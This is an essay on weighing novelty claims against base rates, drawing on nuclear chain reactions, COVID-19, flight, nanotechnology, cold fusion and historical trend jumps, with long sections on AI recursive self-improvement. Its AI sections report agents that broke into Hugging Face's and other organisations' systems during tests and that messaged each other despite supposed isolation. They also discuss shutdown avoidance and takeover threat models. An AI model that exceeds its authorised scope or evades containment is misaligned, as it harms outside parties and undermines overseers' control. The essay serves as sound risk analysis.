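
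Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, knew much more about atoms and still dismissed the idea. In September 1933 he told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power was "talking moonshine". He had good evidence about the method he knew. Physicists fired particles at atoms, and a particle that hit a nucleus could release more energy than it carried, but so few particles hit a nucleus that the process lost energy overall.

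Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech in London and soon thought of a different method. Physicists had discovered the neutron the year before. It has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it. If an atom released two neutrons after absorbing one, the reaction could spread to two more atoms, then four, then eight.

Whether a chain reaction grows or dies out depends on k, the average number of neutrons from each split atom that go on to split another. If k is 0.9, 100 initial splits lead to 90 more, then 81, and the chain dies out after about 1,000 in all. If k is 2, the number of splits doubles at each step. After 80 doublings, which take less than a millionth of a second, the chain has split nearly a kilogram of uranium and released as much energy as more than 15,000 tonnes of TNT.

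In 1933 Szilard's idea met every condition except the third. He had specified a mechanism that no chemical explosive used and that would clearly affect the energy released, but he didn't know of an element in which it would work. He tried beryllium and indium without success, and in December 1938 he told the British Admiralty, which was keeping his patent secret, that there was no longer any point in maintaining it.

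In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found evidence that neutrons could split uranium. By the spring of 1939, groups in Paris and New York had measured more than one new neutron for each atom split. The record of chemical explosives then stopped being a reason to doubt that an atomic bomb was possible, though building one still took six years. Rutherford had wrongly applied what he knew about one method to every possible method. But anyone who declared atomic power certain in 1933 would also have been wrong, since it depended on a property of uranium that had not yet been discovered.

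### A new virus in early 2020

In January 2020, the recent record of new viruses was reassuring. SARS had caused about 8,100 known cases before it died out in 2003, and MERS, which appeared in 2012, had caused about 2,500. Bird flu had killed people who caught it from poultry, but it hadn't spread widely among people.

The SARS, MERS and bird flu outbreaks stayed small for different reasons. MERS and bird flu did not spread easily between people, so each patient infected fewer than one other person on average and the chains of infection died out. SARS spread more easily, and each patient infected two or three others until governments intervened. But patients were most infectious a week or more after they fell ill, so hospitals could isolate them in time.

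At the end of January, Chinese researchers who had studied the first 425 confirmed patients in Wuhan estimated that each infected person was infecting about 2.2 others and that cases were doubling every 7.4 days. At that rate, 1,000 infections become about 700,000 in ten weeks. This ruled out MERS and bird flu as guides, but not SARS, which had spread just as fast at first.

Unlike with SARS, people could pass on the new virus before they felt ill, or without ever feeling ill. Evidence for this built up in February and March. On the cruise ship Diamond Princess, about 700 of the 3,700 people on board caught the virus, and nearly half of them had no symptoms when they were tested. Isolating the sick couldn't stop an infection that healthy-looking people were spreading. By late February there were large outbreaks in Italy, Iran and South Korea, so the virus was spreading this way outside China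 too.

Forecasters who gave up comparing COVID-19 with SARS could still use the record of influenza, which also spreads before people feel ill. The new strains of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009 all spread around the world. Transmission before symptoms moved COVID-19 from the SARS reference class to the influenza one, which had an alarming base rate.

### AI that does AI research

Some people make a similar claim about artificial intelligence. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news article, summarises a paper by a group that includes the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The group describes a loop in which AI systems take over research work and help build more capable successors, which speed up the research further. Companies can run many copies of a system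 at once, so full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now develop the most advanced models. The group doesn't treat a runaway as certain, because shortages of hardware, the difficulty of automating everything or diminishing returns to research could prevent it.

Technologies have helped to produce or improve themselves before. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and computers help engineers design faster chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues accept in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that most technologies arguably have some feedback of this kind. But in industries from farming to semiconductors, new ideas have become harder to find as the technology improved, so steady progress has needed more and more research. None of those feedback loops could sustain an acceleration by itself.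 If AI is an exception, it is because the loop is much stronger when the technology can do the researchers' own job.

People can easily confuse weak and strong claims about recursive self-improvement. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill point out in a 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that some people use the term for any feedback at all, while others reserve it for fully automated research or for faster-than-exponential growth. AI certainly improves itself in the first sense, but that doesn't show that it will in the others.

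### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if companies stopped adding people and chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Their rough calculation goes like this:

1. If better algorithms let a company get the same results with 1% less computing, its models gain about 0.065 points on the index.
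2. Suppose each extra point makes the company's research 15% more productive. Then 0.065 points makes it about 1% more productive.
3. In the past, algorithms have improved at about the same rate as research effort has grown, so 1% more research leads to about a 1% further improvement.
4. So at 15% a point, each gain reproduces itself, and above 15% the gains grow.

To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When the first model came out, AI gave engineers no clear speed-up. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, though Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. At 9% a point, a 1% gain leads to another 0.6%, then 0.35%, and so on, for a total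 of about 2.4%. The loop more than doubles the original gain and then dies out, as a nuclear chain reaction does when k is 0.6.

They expect the gain per point to rise, and the figure for the latest models could be much higher than the 9% average over 16 points. Cunningham and Whitfill say they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

The futurist Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, while Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough. The gap shows how uncertain these calculations are, but in both the loop is too weak to sustain itself. Naam adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

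*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) explains why fast progress doesn't settle the question. It defines a "reproduction number" for AI research, similar to the one for a virus. The number is the gain in research productivity that an improvement makes possible, times the share of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next model, divided by how much harder further progress has become. If an improvement could make research 10% more productive, half of that gain gets through, and further progress becomes 8% harder, the number is 5/8 and the effect fades. If all of the gain gets through, the number is 10/8 and the effect grows. In the paper's basic model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing this number. So a company can move very fast with a number below 1, and another can pass 1 before anyone notices.

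Anthropic has published the most evidence about its own loop. It reported that the share of its AI research and development led by its AI systems rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. According to InfoCom, this means people supervised only the general direction of the work. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the share of work that AI leads doesn't measure how much faster the work goes.

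Sceptics have questioned the second point. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of whether models can reproduce the results of published research. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and passed almost all of the test fifteen months later. Gary Marcus, in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, answered that the company had shown only faster coding under human control, and that human-level AI would need new ideas. Amdahl's law describes a related limit, which is that the parts of a process that are not sped up restrict the overall gain. If writing code takes half of a research team's time and AI makes it instant, the team works only twice as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

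Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its research overall have been rising. In August 2026 it said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the same document, Anthropic was less sure and considered a speed-up of more than 2 plausible. In documents published with two later models, it estimated the speed-up at 1.5 or more and then at about 1.7, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

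METR then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far that the loop is having a large effect. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that a faster build-up of computing power for training didn't cause this. It tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On that guess, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

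The finding has weaknesses. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts this drawback but says that publishing the details could help others go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

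A doubled pace still doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because AI companies were adding chips throughout. The most suggestive evidence that it can comes from informal staff polls, in which employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If research effort had doubled, the loop would pass Cunningham and colleagues' threshold as long as the newer model scored less than about five points higher than Mythos 5. But people are bad at judging their own productivity, and research also needs experiments that take computing power, so the true gain is almost certainly smaller.

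Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* sums up the argument that followed METR's report. Naam's claim in September that there was no sign of an acceleration is now hard to maintain, but his case for diminishing returns survives. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas support that case with evidence that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics because both reward enormous persistence in trying things, and in mathematics models went from failing at four-digit sums to solving famous problems in about three years. That is a reason to expect many quick gains, but the easy discoveries could run out.

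Even a loop above the threshold needn't produce a sudden explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that capabilities can't approach infinity in a finite time unless the time each cycle takes rapidly shrinks to zero. A cycle takes about ten billionths of a second in a bomb and several days for a virus. In AI, it includes training and testing a new model, which takes months. Burtsev likewise calculates that a gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the gain grows by at most 20% every six months, however many chips the company has.

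### Failed claims had mechanisms too

A sceptic can object that nearly every failed novelty claim came with a mechanism. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s because the population was growing faster than the food supply. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons said they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature by packing hydrogen into metal. Bankers had a mechanism to explain why securitisation made mortgages safe. A clever person can always think of a mechanism, and if failed claims have them about as often as successful ones, having one is almost no evidence that a claim is true (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

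The objection is right about mechanisms in general, which is why the other three conditions matter. Ehrlich's claim fails the second condition, because Thomas Malthus had described the same mechanism in 1798 and harvests had broadly kept up since then. They kept up again in the 1970s, helped by new varieties of wheat and rice. The third condition is that the mechanism must operate somewhere under conditions like those in the claim. Fusion in a jar fails it, because fusion happens in the Sun at millions of degrees but other laboratories couldn't reliably reproduce it at room temperature. Securitisation fails the fourth, because spreading losses didn't protect against a nationwide fall in house prices.

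These judgments are easier in hindsight than they were at the time. A claim can also meet all four conditions and still turn out wrong because an opposing cause is stronger. Meeting them is a reason to move away from the base rate, by an amount that depends on the strength of the evidence.

AI's research loop meets the conditions better than the failed cases did, but it doesn't fully meet all of them. Researchers have specified the mechanism well enough to write equations for it and debate the values in them. The second condition is harder to judge, because computers have helped design better computers for decades without setting off runaway improvement. But those computers assisted engineers, and a system that leads a quarter of a company's research does something no earlier tool did.

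On the third condition, METR has good evidence that AI speeds up research directed by people, but nobody has seen a loop that sustains itself, with or without people. The runaway claim is roughly where Szilard's was in 1933, with a clear mechanism and an unmeasured number that could be above or below 1. Researchers' rough estimates of the number for AI have so far been below 1, but they have almost no data on how much a more capable model adds to research.

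Whether a claim meets the fourth condition depends on what it predicts. The loop acts directly on the pace of AI progress, so past technologies are a weak reason to expect that pace to stay steady. It acts only indirectly on the chance of a catastrophe. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might get much better at easily checked work, such as optimising code, without improving as much at other work. Even broad improvements could take years to spread through the economy. Someone who predicts a catastrophe therefore also has to explain how people would lose control and why they couldn't recover it, and each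 of these further mechanisms has to meet the same four conditions.

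## Existence proofs and working prototypes

A new mechanism isn't much of a reason to set a base rate aside until someone has seen it work. People who make novelty claims usually offer an existence proof or a prototype as evidence that it does. An existence proof is something already in the world that shows a thing is physically possible. A prototype is a working artefact that does, on a small scale, what the claim predicts.

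Nuclear fusion is a good example of how much each one establishes:

- The Sun is an existence proof. It gets its energy by fusing hydrogen, so no law of physics forbids that.
- Hydrogen bombs and experimental reactors are prototypes. They show that people can cause fusion too.
- Only a power station that sold fusion electricity at a price people would pay could show that fusion is useful at scale, and nobody has built one.

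We can't tell from an existence proof or a working prototype when a technology will be ready for practical use. Fusion powers the Sun, and the first hydrogen bomb was tested more than 70 years ago, but there are still no commercial fusion power plants.

An existence proof also covers only what the example does. The Sun holds its fusion fuel together with its own enormous gravity, which no engineer can copy. The question is whether the planned machine would share whatever makes the example work.

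### Birds and the Wright brothers

Birds were the existence proof for heavier-than-air flight, and the astronomer Simon Newcomb thought people made too much of them. Today in Science History dates his essay on flying machines to 22 October 1903. In the version reprinted in his book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, he sets out the popular argument roughly like this:

1. A little bird can fly without knowing any physics.
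2. People are far cleverer than birds and have already done things no animal can, such as sending messages across oceans.
3. So people will learn to fly.

Newcomb replied that "the example of the bird does not prove that man can fly." A bird steers itself, but a flying machine would have to carry a pilot, who weighs more than any flying bird. Engineers had nothing like muscle to move the wings. Since only speed keeps such a machine in the air, he couldn't see how the pilot would land it.

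Newcomb's main argument was about size. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area. He imagined a machine small enough to fit in a watch case that could carry a button around a room. Each larger copy would fly less well than the last, and he doubted that any size could carry a person.

Newcomb was right that the argument from birds has a gap, and his arithmetic was correct. But earlier in the same essay he explained that a tilted wing can carry any weight if it moves fast enough. Lift grows with the square of speed, so a machine with doubled dimensions can stay up by flying about 41% faster. That takes roughly 11 times the power, and Newcomb reckoned that an engine of twice the size would give less than eight times. So flight needed lighter engines or a better design, which was a hard engineering problem, but no law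 of nature ruled it out.

By then there was better evidence than birds. In the 1890s the German engineer Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides on wings that carried his weight, and unmanned steam-powered models built by the American scientist Samuel Langley had flown about a kilometre. Newcomb mentioned only the failure of Langley's full-sized machine. He concluded that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could carry people long distances through the air, and considered this as well demonstrated as any physical fact could be. He also cited a base rate, writing that almost without exception, people had solved problems that defeated their predecessors only by discovering some means those before them had no idea of.

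The Wright brothers flew eight weeks after the article appeared, on 17 December 1903, with a petrol engine, wood, cloth and wire. According to the National Air and Space Museum's *Milestones of Flight*, the first flight lasted 12 seconds and covered 120 feet, and the longest of the day lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet. The machine kept its speed and landed at a point as high as its starting point, so it hadn't just glided downhill. NASA's *120th Anniversary of the First Powered, Controlled Flight* reports that the Flyer was wrecked beyond repair after its fourth flight.

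The Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903 was about as clear a test as a prototype can provide. Everyone could agree beforehand on what would count as success, and nobody needed a theory to interpret the result. But the flight didn't show that aeroplanes would be useful, and it didn't strictly refute Newcomb, whose conclusion was about long distances. By 1905 the brothers could stay up for 39 minutes, and in 1909 the US Army bought one of their aeroplanes.

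### What the living cell proved about nanotechnology

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described "molecular assemblers", devices that would hold molecules in exactly the right positions to react. He thought they could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, thought they were physically impossible. Their letters to each other appear in Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003).

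Smalley argued that an assembler would need tiny fingers to control every atom in a reaction, and that these would be too fat and too sticky. Drexler answered with an existence proof. Every living cell contains enzymes, which speed up particular reactions, and ribosomes, which build proteins, and both do precise chemistry without such fingers.

Smalley accepted that a device like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he wrote that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water and can't make silicon crystals, steel, or most of the other materials modern technology depends on. He asked Drexler which liquid his assemblers would use instead.

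Drexler replied that his proposed factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together, and his calculations suggested that this could be as reliable as the switches in a computer. He may be right, but by then the cell was no longer an example of what he was proposing. The cell proves that molecular machines can build precise structures in water. Drexler had only calculations to support his claim that dry machines could build almost anything.

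Smalley went too far as well when he concluded that Drexler's failure to give a working strategy showed he implicitly agreed the idea couldn't work. Nobody had a working design for an aeroplane in 1900 either, yet aeroplanes turned out to be possible.

The National Research Council, which advises Congress, examined the question soon afterwards in *A Matter of Size* (2006). The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes the key passage in *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. The reviewers thought that biological systems working outside a cell could be a model for future manufacturing, but that the reliability of such systems was very hard to predict. There seemed to be no experiments to support a prediction, so they recommended doing some.

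Experimenters now have a very small prototype. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026) describes using specially made molecules as tools to place pairs of carbon atoms on a silicon surface at 4 degrees above absolute zero, which is too cold for liquid water. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) reports adding and removing atoms in this way.

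So Drexler was right that positioning molecules can produce a chosen reaction without an enzyme or a liquid. But Smalley had allowed that a very short list of reactions might work, and the experiments don't yet show whether the list is long. Placing a few atoms at temperatures near absolute zero also doesn't show that anyone could run a factory this way. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* itself calls such methods a prerequisite for eventual products.

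### A prototype that nobody could repeat

When Fleischmann and Pons announced fusion at room temperature in March 1989, they claimed to have a prototype. It was only a pair of electrodes connected to a battery and placed in a jar of heavy water, which is water made with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. They said it gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain.

Laboratories around the world tried to repeat the cold fusion experiment within hours, and the US government asked a panel of scientists to assess the claims. According to the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), some laboratories found extra heat, usually on and off, but most didn't. Greco's *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports* (2021) counts 13 negative results among 18 experiments.

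Excess heat was weak evidence for cold fusion even when experimenters found it, because heat is hard to measure and a small error can look like a discovery. A better test was to look for the products of fusion. Deuterium fusion that releases one watt of heat must also produce about a trillion new atoms of tritium or helium every second, usually with radiation that is easier to detect than the heat. Fleischmann and Pons had reported a billion times too few neutrons for the heat they claimed.

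Theory also counted against them. Greco explains that deuterium atoms inside the palladium electrode are at least 0.17 nanometres apart, farther than the 0.074 nanometres between the two atoms in an ordinary deuterium molecule. Even at that shorter distance, an amount of deuterium as heavy as the Sun would produce about one fusion a year.

The panel still couldn't disprove every claim of cold fusion. Even the strongest supporters agreed that the experiment often failed for unknown reasons, so they could dismiss any negative result as another such failure. The panel called the evidence unpersuasive and recommended modest funding for careful experiments, which seems a sensible response to a claim that would be revolutionary if true.

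Later work supports this. When the government reviewed cold fusion again in 2004, only one reviewer thought anyone had conclusively demonstrated it. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019) reports that several institutions then tested it together to a high standard and found no evidence of it.

Bench-top fusion made headlines again in 2025, with a different device. The University of British Columbia's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025) describes a small particle accelerator that fuses deuterium in a palladium target. Using electricity to pack more deuterium into the metal raised the fusion rate by 15% on average. The team detected neutrons instead of relying on heat, and said that other researchers could reproduce the result. The device used more energy than it produced. Physicists already knew that fusion could happen on a laboratory bench, having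 caused it by firing deuterium at a solid target as early as 1934. Fleischmann and Pons needed to show that a jar could produce useful energy, which no one has done.

### The brain as an existence proof

People who expect AI to match human abilities often point to the brain. Their argument goes like this:

1. A human brain can learn almost any job, make plans and do science.
2. The brain is a physical object.
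3. So physics allows a physical object to have general intelligence.
4. So people can build a machine that has it.

The third step is as solid as the conclusion that physics allows flight. The fourth has the same gap that Newcomb found in the argument from birds. Someone could object, as Smalley did about enzymes, that the brain's abilities depend on living cells. But much of what a brain does is process information, and a sum has the same answer whether neurons or transistors compute it. AI models can also already write, program and hold a conversation, so the fourth step now has prototypes behind it and relies much less on the brain as evidence.

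Someone can accept the whole argument without expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) agree that AGI is possible, and even likely eventually, but they put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%. By "transformative" they mean AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less.

They see cost as the biggest obstacle. They estimate that a brain performs between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ calculations a second, and that computers are about 100,000 times less efficient than brains in both cost and energy. They expect hardware to improve by a factor of 100 at most within 15 years. Allowing for the possibility that an AI needs far less or far more computing than a brain, they put the chance of running an AI for under $25 an hour at 16%. They then multiply this by the probabilities of nine other conditions,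 including good robots, enough chip factories and no war that stops progress.

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" (2023) multiplies ten probabilities and acknowledges that this is almost bound to give a low answer. Ten steps with an 80% chance each have a combined chance of only 11%. The paper's two steps about software look more likely now than they did in 2023. But even if both were certain, its total would rise only to about 1.7%, so anyone who disagrees has to dispute its figures for cost, robots, factories and politics.

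They also point out that cost matters much less for some dangers than for others. Taking over most human work would need huge numbers of cheap AI systems. A system far more capable than people would only have to attack humanity once, so it could be very expensive.

The brain doesn't show that anything much more intelligent than a person is possible. Similarly, birds were no evidence that aeroplanes could fly faster than sound, because no bird does, though aeroplanes have done so since 1947. There are good reasons to think brains are nowhere near the limit. They have to fit through the birth canal, they run on about 20 watts, and their signals travel far more slowly than those in a chip. But these are arguments about what limits a brain, and the existence of brains doesn't settle them.

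The human brain also doesn't show what a machine would want. People care about food, status and their children largely because of how they evolved, and a machine with a different history might care about none of these. So we can't conclude from human ambition that AI would try to dominate us, or from human kindness that it would treat us well.

### The animals that met humans

Worried people have another existence proof, which they take from what happened to large animals when humans spread around the world:

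1. Humans became far more capable than other animals.
2. Many large species died out soon after humans reached them, and humans were a major cause.
3. So a more capable species can wipe out others, even without meaning to.
4. AI that was far more capable than people would stand to us as we stood to those animals.
5. So AI could wipe us out.

The first three steps are reasonable, although scientists still argue about how much the changing climate contributed. They rebut the claim that greater intelligence could never be dangerous to those without it. The fourth step is an analogy. Freitas-Groff defends it by saying that most arguments about the danger of AI concern intelligence in general or sudden jumps in ability, so they should apply to intelligent species as well. He also accepts that the biological causes of extinction may differ from anything AI would do.

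They probably are. Humans hunted mammoths for meat, and an AI system doesn't eat. It would need land and electricity, though, and most of the harm people do to animals today comes from using the land they live on. Mammoths also didn't design humans, couldn't test them in advance and couldn't switch them off. That counts heavily against the analogy as long as people keep those advantages, but the two sides disagree about whether they will.

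There are billions more chickens than there would have been without humans, but people decide how they live and die. If the analogy holds, a species can survive without controlling how it lives.

### Prototypes of what people fear from AI

An AI model that finds security flaws when asked to is a prototype of a capability, but not of the outcome people fear. In that outcome, AI systems do things nobody authorised, people can't stop them, and the harm becomes enormous.

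In 2026 the first part of that outcome happened on a small scale. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI models that can carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI and METR published reports on the incident in August. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests that were set up wrongly.

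These cases show that AI agents can go beyond what their makers allow, on real systems, without anyone intending it. That refutes the claim that AI will only ever act within its limits. The cases also show that the people in charge can be slow to notice. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

The cases are much weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe. Both companies had asked their models to hack something, so the models were doing roughly the task they were given, but against the wrong target. In Anthropic's case, the people who set up the tests were partly at fault. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have had a narrow goal, and OpenAI moved to contain them once it had identified them. A prototype of losing control would be a system that people tried to stop and couldn't.

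Suppose there is a 90% chance of seeing incidents like these by now if AI is on course for a catastrophe, and a 45% chance if it is just powerful software that companies test carelessly. The likelihood ratio is 2, so someone who put the risk at 1% should raise it to about 2%, and someone who put it at 20% should raise it to about 33%. Those who think such incidents would be rare in a safe world should raise their estimates by more.

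The two sides also disagree about how easily the harm could grow. Newcomb was right that a flying machine doesn't work at every size, and small-scale harm may not scale up either. Companies fix flaws after an attack, and damaging one firm's computers is a long way from killing large numbers of people. But software is much easier to scale than an aeroplane. Anyone with enough chips can run a thousand copies of an agent as easily as one, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

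Nobody can build a full prototype of a catastrophe that kills everyone, so a sceptic who insists on seeing one will accept the evidence only when it's too late to use. Researchers can still look for the missing parts in closed test environments, for example by checking whether agents try to avoid being shut down and how often they succeed. Environments that are meant to be closed sometimes aren't, though. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

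## What a measured trend can show

A prototype shows what a device did on one occasion, while a series of measurements over many years can show that something new is at work, or that a familiar process is about to produce something nobody has seen. Either finding supports the claim that "this time is different", but for different reasons.

Suppose two valleys each have a lake behind a dam 9.5 metres high, and a warden measures both lakes every January. Her last five readings, in metres, are:

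- East lake: 5, 6, 7, 8, 9
- West lake: 1, 2, 3, 6, 9

Neither valley has ever flooded, so a villager who counts past floods gets a base rate of zero for both. But the east lake has risen by 1 metre every year, and another 1-metre rise will take it over the dam. The flood would be unprecedented even though the lake would be rising at its usual rate. The yearly rises are therefore a better guide to next year than the number of past floods.

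The west lake rose by 1 metre a year and then by 3 metres a year. This trend break is evidence of a new cause, such as a stream that has changed course. The warden can't tell from the readings what the cause is, and she may just have a faulty gauge. When she read 6 metres, she couldn't know whether one storm had added 2 extra metres or the lake would keep rising faster. The next reading, 9 metres, makes a single storm a less likely explanation.

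To predict that the east lake will flood, the warden only needs a reason to think that the old causes will continue. They might not. For example, if the valley widens near the top, the same amount of water will raise the lake by less.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, collected historical trends to see how often they break. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) measures the size of a jump by how many years ahead of the past trend it was. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it now stands at 800, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, so it is 95 years early.

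The researchers counted anything more than 10 years early as a jump and anything at least 100 years early as a large one. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new figure fell well outside any plausible continuation.

Researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twenty trends had at least one jump, 15 had a large one, and 12 (32%) had a large, robust one. The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to jump, so 32% is more of an upper limit than an estimate for technology in general. On average, a trend had a large, robust jump about once in a thousand years, though that average includes long periods with very little data.

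*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events behind the large, robust jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun (a German cannon of the First World War), nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile, and a superconductor that worked at a much higher temperature than earlier ones.

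Many famous inventions aren't on the list. Penicillin caused no jump in the trend for American syphilis deaths, because they were already falling fast. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that helped set off the present boom in AI, was only a few years ahead of its trend in 2012. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out.

Some of the ten jumps resemble the west lake. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example, because the chain reaction was a new cause. The first ones were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate.

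Other jumps were more like the east lake. Ships were the fastest way to cross the Atlantic until 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years, but none had been able to fly the 1,600 miles without stopping. The record of crossing times shows a sudden break, but someone who tracked the speed and range of aeroplanes could have predicted it. Grace makes the same point about the missile, because rockets had been improving faster than aeroplanes.

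The size of a jump also depends on which trend you compare it with. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which puts it about 400 years ahead of a steady trend. But the Royal Navy's biggest ships had been growing at an accelerating pace, and if that was the real trend, the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years early.

Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. This suggests that a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress, but Grace calls it a quick observation that needs checking.

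### Six tests for an economic singularity

Some people predict a singularity, in which improvements in computers make economic growth accelerate enormously. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus worked out which statistics should change if they are right. He defined the singularity as the point when the economy grows more than 20% a year.

He starts by asking whether computers can replace other things firms need, especially workers. Suppose a firm answers customers' letters using clerks and computers. If computers can write the replies, the firm can switch to them as they get cheaper, and its costs keep falling. If a clerk still has to read every letter, cheaper computers soon make little difference to its costs.

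The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can replace one input with another. It is above 1 if firms respond to a cheaper input by using so much more of it that its share of their spending rises. If it is above 1 for the whole economy, computers do a growing share of production, including the production of more computers, so growth speeds up.

Nordhaus tested six predictions on American data:

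| Indicator | What should happen as the singularity approaches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | Ambiguous (close to 1) |
| Productivity growth | Speeds up | Negative (much slower since 1970) |
| Capital's share of national income | Rises towards 100% | Weakly positive |
| Capital relative to output | Rises faster and faster | Negative (slowly falling) |
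| Information capital, such as computers and software, as a share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | Weakly positive |
| Growth that official statistics miss | Shows up as faster productivity growth outside the technology industry | Negative |

Nordhaus then used the two positive tests to estimate how far away the singularity was. In his model, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%. The share was roughly 40% and rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, so it would reach 80% in about 2100. The information capital test would take more than a century to meet. Nordhaus published the final version of the paper in a journal in 2021.

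This is a good model for anyone claiming that this time is different, because Nordhaus named the numbers that should move and the direction they should move in. But he got his dates by extending a straight line, which assumes that nothing will speed up, and the people whose claim he was testing predict that it will. If they are right, his dates are too late. The negative results are also weaker than they look, because in one of his simulations the economy is heading for a singularity from the start, but growth takes about 70 years to become extremely fast. Someone testing that economy early on could easily find nothing unusual.

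The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the tests every month. The lab kept productivity growth, capital's share and information capital. It dropped two tests because the data are hard to get. It also dropped the ratio of capital to output because it might rise early in a transformation and fall later, and a test that could go either way has a likelihood ratio close to 1. It added others, such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of 12 indicators.

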